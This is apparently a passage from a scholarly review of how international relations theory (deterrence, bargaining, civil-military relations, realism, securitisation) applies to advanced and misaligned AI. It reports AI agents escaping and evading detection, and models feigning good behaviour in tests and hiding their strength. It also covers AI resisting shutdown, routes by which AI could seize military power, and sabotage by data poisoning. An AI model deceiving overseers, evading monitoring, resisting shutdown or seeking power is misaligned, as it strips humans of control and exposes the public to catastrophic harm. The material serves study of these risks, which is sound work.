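Even if nuclear deterrence is safe, governments may not think so. Mueller argues that leaders' expectations of AGI matter more for preventing war than what it can actually do. He is most concerned about preventive attack, in which a state tries to stop a rival's progress before the rival becomes too strong. The attacker might bomb data centres, hack them or assassinate researchers. Japan's leaders went to war out of strategic desperation in 1941, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similar desperation if they were about to lose the AGI race decisively.

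Mueller describes three ways to discourage an attack. A state can protect its AI industry so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival that the future is tolerable without war. Retaliation requires knowing who attacked, which may be impossible after careful sabotage. Protection can undermine reassurance, because a rival may feel safer if it knows it could still disable the project. Mueller also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, but companies that need investors have good reasons to exaggerate.

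Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to shoot. They also expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but leave those leaders unprepared for an AI they could not control.

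A government's confidence that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack also affects the risk of operational loss of control. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states with more confidence in their second-strike capability are less likely to integrate AI in ways that could lead to escalation at machine speed. The Modern War Institute cites North Korea as a worrying case because it declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangered its command system. If Fearon could persuade insecure governments that their weapons would survive, those governments would have less reason to let a machine decide whether to launch.

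### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues see preventive action as a possible source of stability. They propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, in which each great power knows that rivals will sabotage any attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, and they say this already describes the present. The sabotage would begin with spying and hidden interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, to strikes on data centres. To prevent a wider war, they want states to agree on what each step means, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

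States have two reasons to act when a rival tries to build superintelligence: the rival can dominate everyone else if it controls the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. A threatened state therefore does not have to work out which outcome is more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues think that losing control is the default outcome if AI systems take over AI research at full speed. They contrast the double-digit risks that officials might accept in a race with the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the first atomic test, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

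Fearon's argument gives states, at least nuclear ones, less reason to fear domination, but no less reason to fear an accident, since deterrence, as Danzig pointed out, does not prevent accidents. A state that took the danger of an accident seriously would have to restrain its own AI project too, because sabotaging a rival's would remove only part of that danger.

MAIM is also less like nuclear deterrence than its name suggests. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on the threat of punishment after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of making a project fail before it finishes, so the saboteur has to notice the project in time. In 1949, American weather aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. According to the Modern War Institute essay, there will probably be no equivalent for superintelligence. Even if a rival notices the project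 in time, sabotage might not work. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it relatively easy, while Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it hard to attack effectively.

Sabotage might even cause the accident it is meant to prevent. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest methods that include poisoning a rival's data and corrupting its model. The Modern War Institute essay warns that such tampering could damage whatever keeps a superintelligent system aligned. A botched attack might leave the rival with a system that still worked but no longer had the goals its makers intended.

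### How far the nuclear comparison goes

MAIM is one of many ideas about AI borrowed from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from that history. The comparison holds best at a general level. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and could do harm on a global scale. Nuclear technology depends on uranium and AI on advanced chips, both physical materials that governments can track.

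The analogy between AI and nuclear weapons fails more often in the details. AI is largely software, private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than institutions can. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and controlling them helps less once somebody has released a trained model. There has also been no AI disaster like Hiroshima to make governments agree about the danger.

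Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even where the two differ, because people can still learn from a policy that worked for one and would fail for the other. The philosopher Toby Ord, for instance, studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that even security as strict as at Los Alamos would leave rivals close behind. A laboratory should therefore not postpone safety work in the hope that a secret lead will give it time later. Ord's conclusion is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of an American lead to work on alignment.

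Hatz's list of differences omits the possibility that AI might have goals of its own. The Modern War Institute essay includes it, and finds no nuclear equivalent to the problem of alignment. One of the greatest fears of the Cold War was that a doomsday device would go off by mistake, but the device was a simple object with no will of its own. Nuclear security mostly means controlling people, through locks, treaties and chains of command, while AI safety also means controlling the system itself.

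## Treating AI as an actor: deterrence, bargaining and civil-military relations

A scholar who applies a theory of conflict to a misaligned AI system has to treat the system as a party with aims. International relations scholars have some practice at this, since they write about what France wants even though a state isn't a person. In *We're all going to die?* (September 2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky asks which existing theory would suit AI best. He considers nuclear deterrence the obvious candidate, because his field has studied it for eighty years, but doubts that it fits.

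### What a machine has to lose

Deterrence needs an opponent with something to lose. John Herz, a theorist of the early nuclear age, wrote in 1957 that air power and nuclear weapons had dissolved the "hard shell" that once protected a state from its enemies. Gunitsky says that every country has since put itself up as collateral, and that this is why deterrence works. A misaligned AI has no population, territory or industry to threaten. Gunitsky asks how anyone could have deterred the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

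One proposal is to threaten to switch the system off. Gunitsky replies that this works only if the system expects the punishment and values its own continuity, and he doubts that a system with copies on other servers would care. But a system with a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct, so the threat could work in principle, provided the system also believes that good behaviour will keep it running. Lonergan notes that Thomas Schelling defined deterrence as a combination of threats and assurances. AI companies are badly placed to give that assurance because they retire their models when better ones are ready, and a model that expects to be retired within six months has little to lose by misbehaving now.

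### Civilian control of a capable subordinate

Gunitsky finds a closer match in civil-military relations, the study of how governments control their armed forces. A government gives its army the means to defeat an enemy, which the army could also use against the government. Likewise, the abilities that make an AI system useful would make its disobedience dangerous. Payne made a similar comparison in 2018.

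Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal delegates work to an agent who often knows more about it and may want something else. Gunitsky cites *Armed Servants*, in which Peter Feaver analyses civilian control of the military in these terms. In Feaver's account, soldiers weigh what they would gain by "shirking" against the chance that civilians will catch them and the punishment that would follow. Shirking includes pursuing their own policy as well as carrying out orders slowly. Suppose a general values shirking at 5 and punishment at -20. The general obeys if the chance of getting caught is above one in four.

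AI developers can watch their agents more closely than any defence ministry can watch its generals. They can record everything a model writes and test it in thousands of invented situations, although OpenAI still missed its escaped agents for days. Punishing a model is harder, which is a weakness of both Gunitsky's preferred theory and the one he rejected. No amount of monitoring would make a general obey if he had nothing to lose from being punished. The comparison works better if developers use what they detect to stop or retrain the model, although a minister who catches a general plotting has no equivalent of retraining.

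Armies also obey for reasons other than fear. The American armed forces are extremely powerful, but they have never threatened civilian rule, according to *Why the U.S. Military Has Never Threatened Civilian Governance* (Voss 2026). Samuel Huntington, whose theory Feaver wanted to improve on, attributed military obedience to professional training, which teaches officers to accept civilian authority. Alignment is the nearest equivalent for AI.

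However, soldiers have families among the people they would have to attack, and they can refuse an unlawful order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. An army of perfectly obedient machines would solve Feaver's problem but would also let whoever commanded it overthrow the government.

### Coup-proofing and its price

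Rulers who distrust their generals often deliberately weaken their armies, a practice political scientists call coup-proofing. They promote officers for loyalty over competence, divide the command and keep units from sharing information. This makes the army less able to seize the capital, but also less able to win a war. Gunitsky thinks this trade-off "perfectly mirrors" the one between an AI system's capability and its alignment. He counts sandboxing, which means running a system in isolation from the outside world, as coup-proofing for AI.

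The parallel with civil-military relations holds for sandboxing, which limits what an agent can do regardless of its aims but also makes it less useful. The parallel is weaker for dividing command among several agents. Rival generals check each other because each has his own ambitions, but two copies of the same model may share a goal and have no reason to report each other.

Promotion for loyalty is the weakest parallel with AI. A ruler can appoint a mediocre nephew whose fortunes depend on the family. Developers have no comparable sign of loyalty, since a capable model can feign good behaviour in tests. They can use a weaker model, which is safer because it can do less harm, but its goals may be no better. A ruler who promotes for loyalty may give up competence, whereas training a model to do what its users mean can make it both more obedient and more useful.

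Coup-proofing helps explain who will give up performance for safety. An autocrat accepts a less effective army when he fears a coup more than an invasion, and he would be the coup's first victim. A company in an AI race may fear its competitors more than its own model, and if it lost control of the model, most of the harm would fall on other people. The company will therefore probably give up less performance than the autocrat does.

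Two weeks after the essay on deterrence, Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Foreign Affairs* that AI might free autocrats from the trade-off altogether. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) explains that a ruler could use AI to watch officials or replace them. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

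The ruler would still need a few engineers to maintain the machines, and those engineers could delay a warning or hide a plot. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the guards who eventually auctioned the Roman Empire. In this argument the AI is a dependable tool and its engineers are the threat, whereas in the earlier essay the AI itself was the unreliable agent. A government that automated its army could face both dangers and might have to control the machines as well as the engineers.

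### Bargaining with a rising power

Scholars of civil-military relations assume that one side gives the orders, while bargaining theorists study when two parties that can hurt each other will fight. James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" argues that because war destroys things both sides want, some peaceful division should leave both better off. Rational states may still fight if they disagree about who would win or cannot trust each other to keep a deal.

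Fearon's 2025 chapter on AGI does not treat AI as an actor. The philosopher Simon Goldstein had already done so in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), which applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and a misaligned AGI.

Suppose humans and an AI dispute a prize worth 100. Humans have an 80 per cent chance of winning a conflict, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 10. The expected payoff from fighting is 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 for the humans and 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 for the AI. Any split that gives the AI between 10 and 30 is better for both than fighting.

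That range can disappear if the two sides disagree about the odds. If humans think they have a 90 per cent chance of winning, they will want at least 80. If the AI thinks its chance is 40 per cent, it will want at least 30, and there isn't enough to satisfy both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into the odds of winning a war, and humans and AI have never fought a war they could learn from. Many people may also refuse to believe that a machine could be an opponent, and so put their chance of victory at 100 per cent.

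A shift in power can cause a war even if both sides agree about the odds. Suppose there are two periods, each with a prize of 100, and whoever wins a conflict in the first period keeps both prizes. Each side loses 10 by fighting, and the AI's chance of winning rises from 20 per cent in the first period to 70 per cent in the second. Fighting in the second period would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 to the AI, so humans could keep at most 40 of that prize in peace. Even if they take the whole first prize, peace gives them only 140. They do better by fighting at once, which gives them 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150.

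| Outcome over two periods | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Humans fight at once | 150 | 30 |
| Best peace humans can count on | 140 | 60 |
| Humans take 100 now and 60 later | 160 | 40 |

Both sides would prefer the last row to fighting at once. But in the second period the AI could get 60 by fighting, so it would have no reason to settle for 40. Humans know this beforehand, so they attack while they are strong. Goldstein's historical examples include Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The AI does best by waiting, so it has a reason to hide how strong it is about to become. If it expects an attack anyway, it may strike first.

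In this example, humans gain by attacking only if the AI's later chance of winning is above 60 per cent. Slower growth could therefore prevent war, and Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI improves and how much AI systems can improve other AI systems. He cites a later paper by Fearon, which found that rational parties may still be able to avoid war if power shifts gradually. He worries that AI will not improve gradually, because some abilities seem to appear suddenly as developers train larger models.

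### What the bargaining model takes for granted

The case for attacking early depends on the example's numbers. If conflict reduced humans' payoff by 10 in each period, fighting at once would be worth 140, no more than peace. Trade could also change the result. If cooperation made the second prize a third larger, humans would do as well from peace as from fighting. Although they do not consider it a complete solution, Salib and Goldstein propose in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems be given basic private-law rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts, so that the systems gain more from peace.

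The model also treats humanity as one player. In practice, a company that earns money from an AI system might not want to attack it, and neither the United States nor China could make an agreement that bound the other. Goldstein thinks how the AI side is organised matters less than the structure of the game, so the model could fit either a single superintelligence or a loose swarm. This conclusion seems hasty, because a swarm without a leader has nobody to accept an offer or make its members keep to it.

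Some disputes have no safe compromise because the side that concedes becomes weaker in every later negotiation. This would happen to an AI that accepted an off switch, or to humans who let an AI improve itself.

Goldstein limits the paper to AI with roughly human-level power, because a far more powerful AI would have no more reason to negotiate with people than people have to negotiate with ants. A reader of the LessWrong blog version, *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, compared the usual picture of AI doom to a hurricane or an asteroid, with which nobody can bargain. If AI improves quickly, the model might apply only briefly.

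Humans must also know that the AI is misaligned. Attacking an aligned AI destroys something valuable for no reason, and if a misaligned AI hides its misalignment, humans may never realise that there is anything to negotiate.

Goldstein also asks how the two sides could limit a war if one began. Human enemies often rely on what Schelling called focal points, obvious stopping places, such as a coastline, that both sides can recognise without discussion. AI may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for the safety of their own, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a computing cluster, or giving AI a territory such as Antarctica.

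The territory would give the two sides a border, but it might also make the AI stronger, which is the sort of power shift Goldstein warns about. He also recommends building AI systems with different designs so that they can't easily act together. That might prevent a revolt, but it would make a peace agreement harder to reach.

So far, philosophers and AI researchers seem to have done more of this work than Fearon's fellow political scientists. The online textbook AI Safety Book teaches how power shifts could lead humans and AI to fight.

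### States under anarchy and machines with goals

Bargaining theory assumes that each side wants the prize. The political scientist John Mearsheimer developed offensive realism to explain why states seek power at all. He argues that a state under anarchy can't be sure of its neighbours' intentions, so its safest course is to become the strongest. Even a state that only wants to survive therefore competes for power.

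AI researchers make a similar argument, called instrumental convergence, which also doesn't depend on malice. Systems with very different goals have reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown, because doing so helps with almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) formalised the idea by defining power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals.

Tinnirello's 2019 chapter, *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, applied realism to AI. It considers both the use of AI in war and a superintelligence that decides it has no further use for people. Rendall and colleagues cite the chapter for the idea that a state with superintelligence could replace anarchy with hierarchy, and add that a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch".

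The comparison fails because Mearsheimer's states have no authority above them and seek power out of fear. An AI system starts under the authority of developers who can inspect it, retrain it and switch it off, so it would be in anarchy only if it escaped. A state with no rivals could also stop building tanks, but an AI that could always use more resources to pursue its goal would keep acquiring them even if it had nothing to fear. Reassurance, which may calm a frightened state, would therefore do little to satisfy such a system.

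The two arguments share a weakness. Pursuing power can be unwise even when power is useful. Kenneth Waltz, another leading realist, thought states should usually seek only as much power as they need for security, because others unite against a state that seeks more. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes the related objection that an AI agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goal. For example, few people organise their lives around getting a billion dollars, though most could use the money.

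In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may predict little, because one often can't tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. Instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* similarly finds that the classic arguments rely heavily on assuming that AI could take over the world very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, an AI has to weigh the risk of failure, much as Waltz's cautious state does, so whether a misaligned system would try to take over depends partly on how hard it would be.

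### How hard it is to seize hard power

Jake Steckler, a former American company commander, thinks overthrowing governments by force would be much harder for AI than many AI safety researchers suggest. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) takes the escapes of 2026 seriously but doubts that they are early steps towards such a takeover. He quotes the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, who describes how a rogue swarm might first gain control of an AI company and then seize hard power once armed forces depended on its systems.

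Steckler sees three ways an AI could defeat an army. It could take over the army's weapons, build its own, or persuade or frighten commanders into standing down. He concentrates on existing weapons. The United States has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and people operate most of their equipment, which is generally locked up and disconnected from the internet. His company had about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He writes that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's military drones mostly use narrow AI and need people to launch them.

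Steckler does not expect this to change quickly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Both show delay in peacetime, but the army gave up nearly all its horses within a few years of entering the Second World War.

He accepts that an AI might overcome any one obstacle but argues that it is unlikely to overcome them all. That is right if the obstacles are independent. With even odds on each of three independent obstacles, an AI has a one in eight chance of overcoming all three. But if all three depend mainly on how capable the AI is, an AI that can overcome one can probably overcome the others, and the combined chance could be close to one in two. An AI also has more chances to succeed if there are several routes to power.

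AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had already disputed the view that advanced AI will spread slowly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Takeover Not Required* criticises optimists who look for a plausible story in which things go well instead of asking what will happen if present trends continue. A sceptic could criticise plausible stories of takeover on the same grounds.

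*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges 2026), published ten days before Steckler's essay, gives more specific reasons why armies might automate. Autonomous systems don't tire, and armies face the competitive pressure to automate that Scharre described. The US Air Force is already developing drones directed from a single crewed aircraft, replacing pilots who could have questioned an order. If machines also replaced officers higher in the chain of command, a hacker, a plotter or a misaligned system might need to capture only a few points in that chain to control most of the force.

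Torges wants armies to copy the safeguards that nuclear states use, including codes that prove an order is genuine, limits on how many weapons any one commander or system can reach, and a rule that more than one person must approve an attack. He expects commanders to welcome the codes and the limits, which protect their authority, but to resist needing someone else's approval.

Steckler and Torges could both be right. Steckler argues from evidence about an army still full of people that soldiers make a takeover difficult, and Torges fears what could happen as armies replace those soldiers. People could also lose control of an AI without losing a war to it. For example, nobody might be able to remove an agent from the internet, even if crews still controlled every tank and helicopter.

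## Existential security and the securitisation of AI

Steckler and Torges ask how well an army could withstand AI. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, argued that dangers on this scale require security policy to start from protecting humanity as a whole. He tried to explain why powerful states so rarely act on this principle, using a theory of how any problem becomes a matter of security.

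### How an issue becomes a matter of security

In the 1990s scholars argued about whether "security" should cover poverty, human rights and the environment as well as war. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, who became known as the Copenhagen School, asked instead what happens when someone calls a problem a security problem. They used "securitisation" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable.

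Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains the steps of securitisation. A speaker with some authority, such as a minister, declares that something valuable faces an existential threat. The thing under threat, or "referent object", is often the state, but it could be an industry, a religious community or a local species. If an audience, perhaps the public or a political elite, accepts the claim, the government can take emergency measures that normal politics would not allow. If the audience does not accept it, the speaker has made only a "securitising move".

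The size of a danger doesn't determine whether people treat it as a security threat. Traffic accidents kill more people each year than terrorists do, but of the two, only terrorism has been used since 2001 to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. Scholars still disagree about how much calling something a security threat achieves by itself. In *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, Vuori (2025) describes a long-standing split between "philosophical" and "sociological" interpretations of the theory, and asks how far a speech act can change its own context.

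Buzan and Wæver extended securitisation theory in 2009 to macrosecuritisation, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state. For AI, it is humanity. Buzan and Wæver expected nations to hold people's loyalty better than humanity could, because a nation usually has a clearly defined outsider to unite against.

### Sears's theory

In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* (2021), Sears argued that humanity's ability to destroy itself is a revolution in the material conditions of world politics. Whether a defence works depends on the threat, so a city wall that protects people from archers does little against cannon. Sears thought that national armies, the balance of power and the doctrine that each state must look after itself could similarly no longer protect people from human-made existential threats.

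Sears described a new condition that he called survival interdependence. Gunitsky, who served on Sears's doctoral committee, explains that each state's survival increasingly depends on what other states do, whether or not it recognises this. For example, a country could stay neutral in a nuclear war and its people could still starve in the nuclear winter that followed.

In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) had already proposed a policy framework for such threats. National security protects the state, mainly from other states and often by force. Human security protects individual people. Sears thought neither was adequate against dangers that could end civilisation, and that national security might even make them worse. Existential security would protect humankind from threats of human origin, from the collapse of civilisation to extinction. States and global institutions would provide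 it through mutual restraint and resilience, and plan for both present and future generations.

Some states would have to restrain themselves more than others. Sears defined a great power as a state whose own capabilities threaten humanity's existence, according to a paper abstract reproduced in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He assessed eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and only China, Russia and the United States met the definition. In another paper, he suggested that nobody has found intelligent species elsewhere in the universe because they may have destroyed themselves when their technology grew faster than their ability to govern it.

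### Why great powers fall back on the nation

In his dissertation, Sears asked why states fail to act on threats to all of humanity. He used the term "macrosecuritisation failure" for cases in which someone with a reasonable claim to authority warns of such a threat and proposes a solution, but states do too little to remove the danger.

Sears described a contest between two narratives. In the first, the danger itself is the enemy and the remedy is shared restraint. In the second, the national narrative, the enemy is another state and the remedy is to become stronger than it. Nobody has the authority to act for humanity, so the outcome depends on which narrative the great powers accept. They accept the national one when they fear their rival more than the common danger. He thought their choice depended on how stable the distribution of power was, which domestic groups could influence the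 government, and what political leaders believed about the threat.

The dissertation examined three cases in detail. The earliest was the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, which Sears followed from 1942 to 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe the problem as preventing destructive uses and a dangerous arms race while sharing the technology's benefits. When Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". But the Soviet Union would not agree to go without the bomb while the United States kept its own. By then, many of the scientists who wanted international control had lost their influence because the national security establishment had taken over the issue.

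The second case was the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned a whole class of weapons. Sears followed it from 1968 to 1972. The third was AI from 2014, the year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and Sears counted this case as a failure. He also looked more briefly at other threats. In his view, the great powers agreed to act on nuclear proliferation and nuclear winter, but not on climate change, biodiversity loss or the abolition of nuclear weapons.

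Sears counts a poor result as part of failure, so his theory needs separate evidence that the national narrative prevailed first and then caused that result. Without such evidence, "national securitisation" would only be another name for the failure. The atomic case provides some, since the proposals for international control came first and then failed because of the rivalry.

### The memorial forum

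Sears defended the dissertation in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. On 15 March 2023 he presented his theory at the International Studies Association's conference in Montreal. He died in a fire in the city the next day, aged 35.

In September 2023, the journal *Global Policy* published a forum on Nathan Sears's work. Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), in *Remembering the scholarship of Nathan Sears*, introduced its five contributions and noted that his 2020 article was still the most cited in the journal's series for early-career scholars. Several contributors disagreed with him in their tributes. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, feared that a global security elite might use the idea to extend existing hierarchies, and Bernstein (2023), in *Existential security and the governance challenge*, discussed the contradictions of securitisation.

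*Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023) questioned Sears's choice of cases. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, so Belfield doubted that the treaty should count as a success. He thought the control of anti-ballistic missiles was a better example of agreement between great powers. He also reported that Sears had planned a paper on AI with two scenarios, "Superintelligence" and "Doomsday Machine".

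Sears himself wrote to Belfield in 2020 that his own work was guilty of "papering-over difference" to create a single humanity, and asked who gets to define humanity and for what purpose.

### Why the bomb stayed

Matthew Rendall, the first author of the 2026 paper on racing to superintelligence, took up Sears's question in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in*, published in the *European Journal of International Relations* in January 2026. At least one of the discipline's established journals has therefore published work that bears on misaligned AI, though the article is mainly about the atomic bomb and AI is a possible extension.

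Rendall summarises the argument in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. When scientists invented the atomic bomb, people disagreed about whether it threatened all of humanity and whether it called for extraordinary measures. Leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, or even a world government. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognised the danger, states had built their defences around the bomb and could not easily give it up. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone is sure it needs controlling.

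Rendall argues that states have kept nuclear weapons because people believe they make major wars rarer, although they would make the next one far worse. Rendall had already called deterrence a "front-loaded good" in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (2022), because the generations closest to the decision get most of the benefits. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, a president who serves four years faces a risk of about 4 per cent, which might seem worth accepting to avoid conventional wars. Each new president faces the same 4 per cent and can make the same choice, but over a century the risk is 63 per cent.

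Surveys suggest that voters do something similar without calculating. Many Americans and Russians have told pollsters that nuclear war has a sizable chance of killing them, but few name it among their country's biggest problems. The threat seems remote to them, and they don't think they can do anything about it.

Rendall concludes that states will use nuclear weapons sooner or later. That follows if the yearly risk stays the same, but not if states keep reducing it fast enough by making deterrence safer. If the risk were 10 per cent for the present generation and halved with each generation after that, the total risk across all generations would never exceed about 19 per cent.

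Rendall doubts that the danger from AI would end once researchers had aligned a superintelligent system, though people often assume it would, which may make AI look like a different kind of problem. Alignment might be less like curing polio than like curing all disease, a comparison he takes from Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung, and a solution might not last. He also borrows an image from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the ladder explodes and kills everyone if anybody reaches the top, and nobody knows where the top is. A company that cares mostly about the near future might always climb one more rung.

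The first part of Rendall's account fits AI well. Bengio and Lindsay disagree about superintelligence today much as politicians disagreed about the atomic bomb in 1946, and companies and armies are coming to depend on AI. The part about later generations fits less well. If AGI arrives as soon as many developers expect, the people who decide to keep developing it will still be alive for any catastrophe it causes. Disbelief in the danger, or fear that others will continue if they stop, would then explain their choice better than indifference to their descendants.

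### Threats and risks in American texts

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) looked for Sears's two narratives in 25 American "speech acts" about AI, including government documents, statements by scientists and technical organisations, and press articles. They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

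The study found that the texts differed in how they described the danger and in who was to be protected. A threat-based text names a direct danger to survival, often a particular adversary, and supports exceptional measures. A risk-based text describes conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions, such as monitoring or safety margins. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times in the document studied. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt mostly with risks and rules. The scientists' statements usually described the danger as one to humanity. They included the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence warning about extinction and longer statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

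| How the text describes the danger | Protects the nation | Protects humanity |
|---|---|---|
| As a threat | National Security Commission on AI; Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" | Center for AI Safety |
| As a risk | Biden's executive order | International Dialogues on AI Safety |

Codes for militarisation made up 10.67 per cent of all codes in the commission's document and 1.60 per cent in the executive order, while codes for regulation made up 3.34 and 20.32 per cent respectively. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to the institutions, since a security commission has a mandate to look for enemies. They also consider whether the party in power mattered, because most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term, but they had too few texts to tell.

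The study covers twenty-five texts from one country, so it cannot show how people talk about AI worldwide. It also measures what speakers said, not whether anybody accepted it. The Copenhagen School calls such statements securitising moves and counts them as successful only if an audience accepts them, so the study would need evidence about audiences to show that any succeeded.

### How Aschenbrenner turns a human threat into a national one

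"Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, is the clearest example of a text that combines the two narratives. Aschenbrenner accepts that superintelligence could go disastrously wrong for everyone, but the essay mentions national security 31 times and humanity only six. It uses the word "existential" seven times, three times about a race with China and only once plainly about the danger that AI poses to humanity. Aschenbrenner worries most that China or another adversary will steal an automated AI researcher just before progress accelerates.

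The structure of an argument is better evidence of a writer's concerns than word counts, since a writer may mention a danger only once and still take it seriously. Aschenbrenner calls his position "AGI realism". He wants governments to treat superintelligence as a national security issue, the United States to stay ahead, and the people in charge to avoid botching the work. Only the last of these concerns the danger to everyone, and he treats that danger as a reason for American leadership, because a lead would leave time for safety work. He dismisses a pause in a few words. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that the essay presents the United States as the representative of a "free world" under threat from China. They add that Aschenbrenner, who founded an AI investment firm, may have professional interests in the matter.

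For a securitisation theorist, Aschenbrenner's prediction of what governments will do once they understand AI can help to fulfil itself, much as a mistaken belief that China was racing could start a real race. Aschenbrenner could answer that he is only predicting, but he also compares his circle to Leo Szilard, Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller, physicists whose advice affected what governments did about the bomb. If he is right about that influence, he is affecting what governments do as well as predicting it.

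### Does national framing make the danger worse?

Sears's history supports the claim that framing a threat in national terms hinders cooperation, but rivalry between great powers might cause both the framing and the failure to cooperate. In that case, changing the language would achieve little. The Cold War offers a partial test. The superpowers remained rivals throughout it but still agreed to limit nuclear proliferation and ban biological weapons, so rivalry alone did not prevent agreement.

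Those agreements required the great powers to give up little, however. The non-proliferation treaty let them keep their own nuclear weapons, and a state with nuclear weapons had less need for biological ones. International control in 1946 would have required the United States to give up the most powerful weapon in the world. How much states had to give up therefore explains Sears's cases about as well as the competing narratives do. That is discouraging for AI, because the states that would have to restrain themselves expect great benefits from it.

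The biological weapons case also gives some support to the opposite view, that national security moves states. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the United States gave up its biological weapons to keep its adversaries from acquiring similar ones, and that states negotiated the convention only afterwards. They think national measures could be a first step towards global ones for AI too, because a government can direct its own agencies more easily than it can start a multilateral project. If the United States made AI companies protect their models from Chinese spies, for example, those models would also be harder for terrorists to steal.

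A government that fears a rival's AI has a reason to build its own faster, but one that fears losing control of AI has a reason to slow down, even if it cares only about its own people. In the worked example of two racing states, leaders became cautious once they thought losing control was bad enough, whether they cared about humanity or only their own country. Belfield similarly concludes from Sears that a nation can't survive unless humanity does, so "existential security is national security". Lewis-Jones, in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*, presents existential security as an alternative to national security, but a government that feared losing control of AI would have the same reason for caution under either. Sears's evidence is therefore strongest against national framing that treats another state as the enemy.

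It may be hard to keep a security establishment focused on the danger from AI itself rather than from rival states. Officials have long experience of foreign powers and almost none of misaligned AI, and they can believe in a race that isn't happening. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb project had failed, and later feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Gunitsky reports that within days of each other in September 2026, China's minister of state security wrote that American AI endangered Chinese infrastructure, and the country's internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping from their test environments. The minister's warning gives China a reason to compete with the United States, while the regulator's gives both countries a reason to keep their own models under control.

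## World government and its alternatives

Sears expected states and global institutions to protect humanity through mutual restraint. Since 1945, other thinkers have argued that separate, heavily armed states cannot restrain themselves forever, and that the political order itself has to change. They made this argument about nuclear weapons, and a few scholars and policy writers have since applied it to AI.

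### The argument from nuclear weapons

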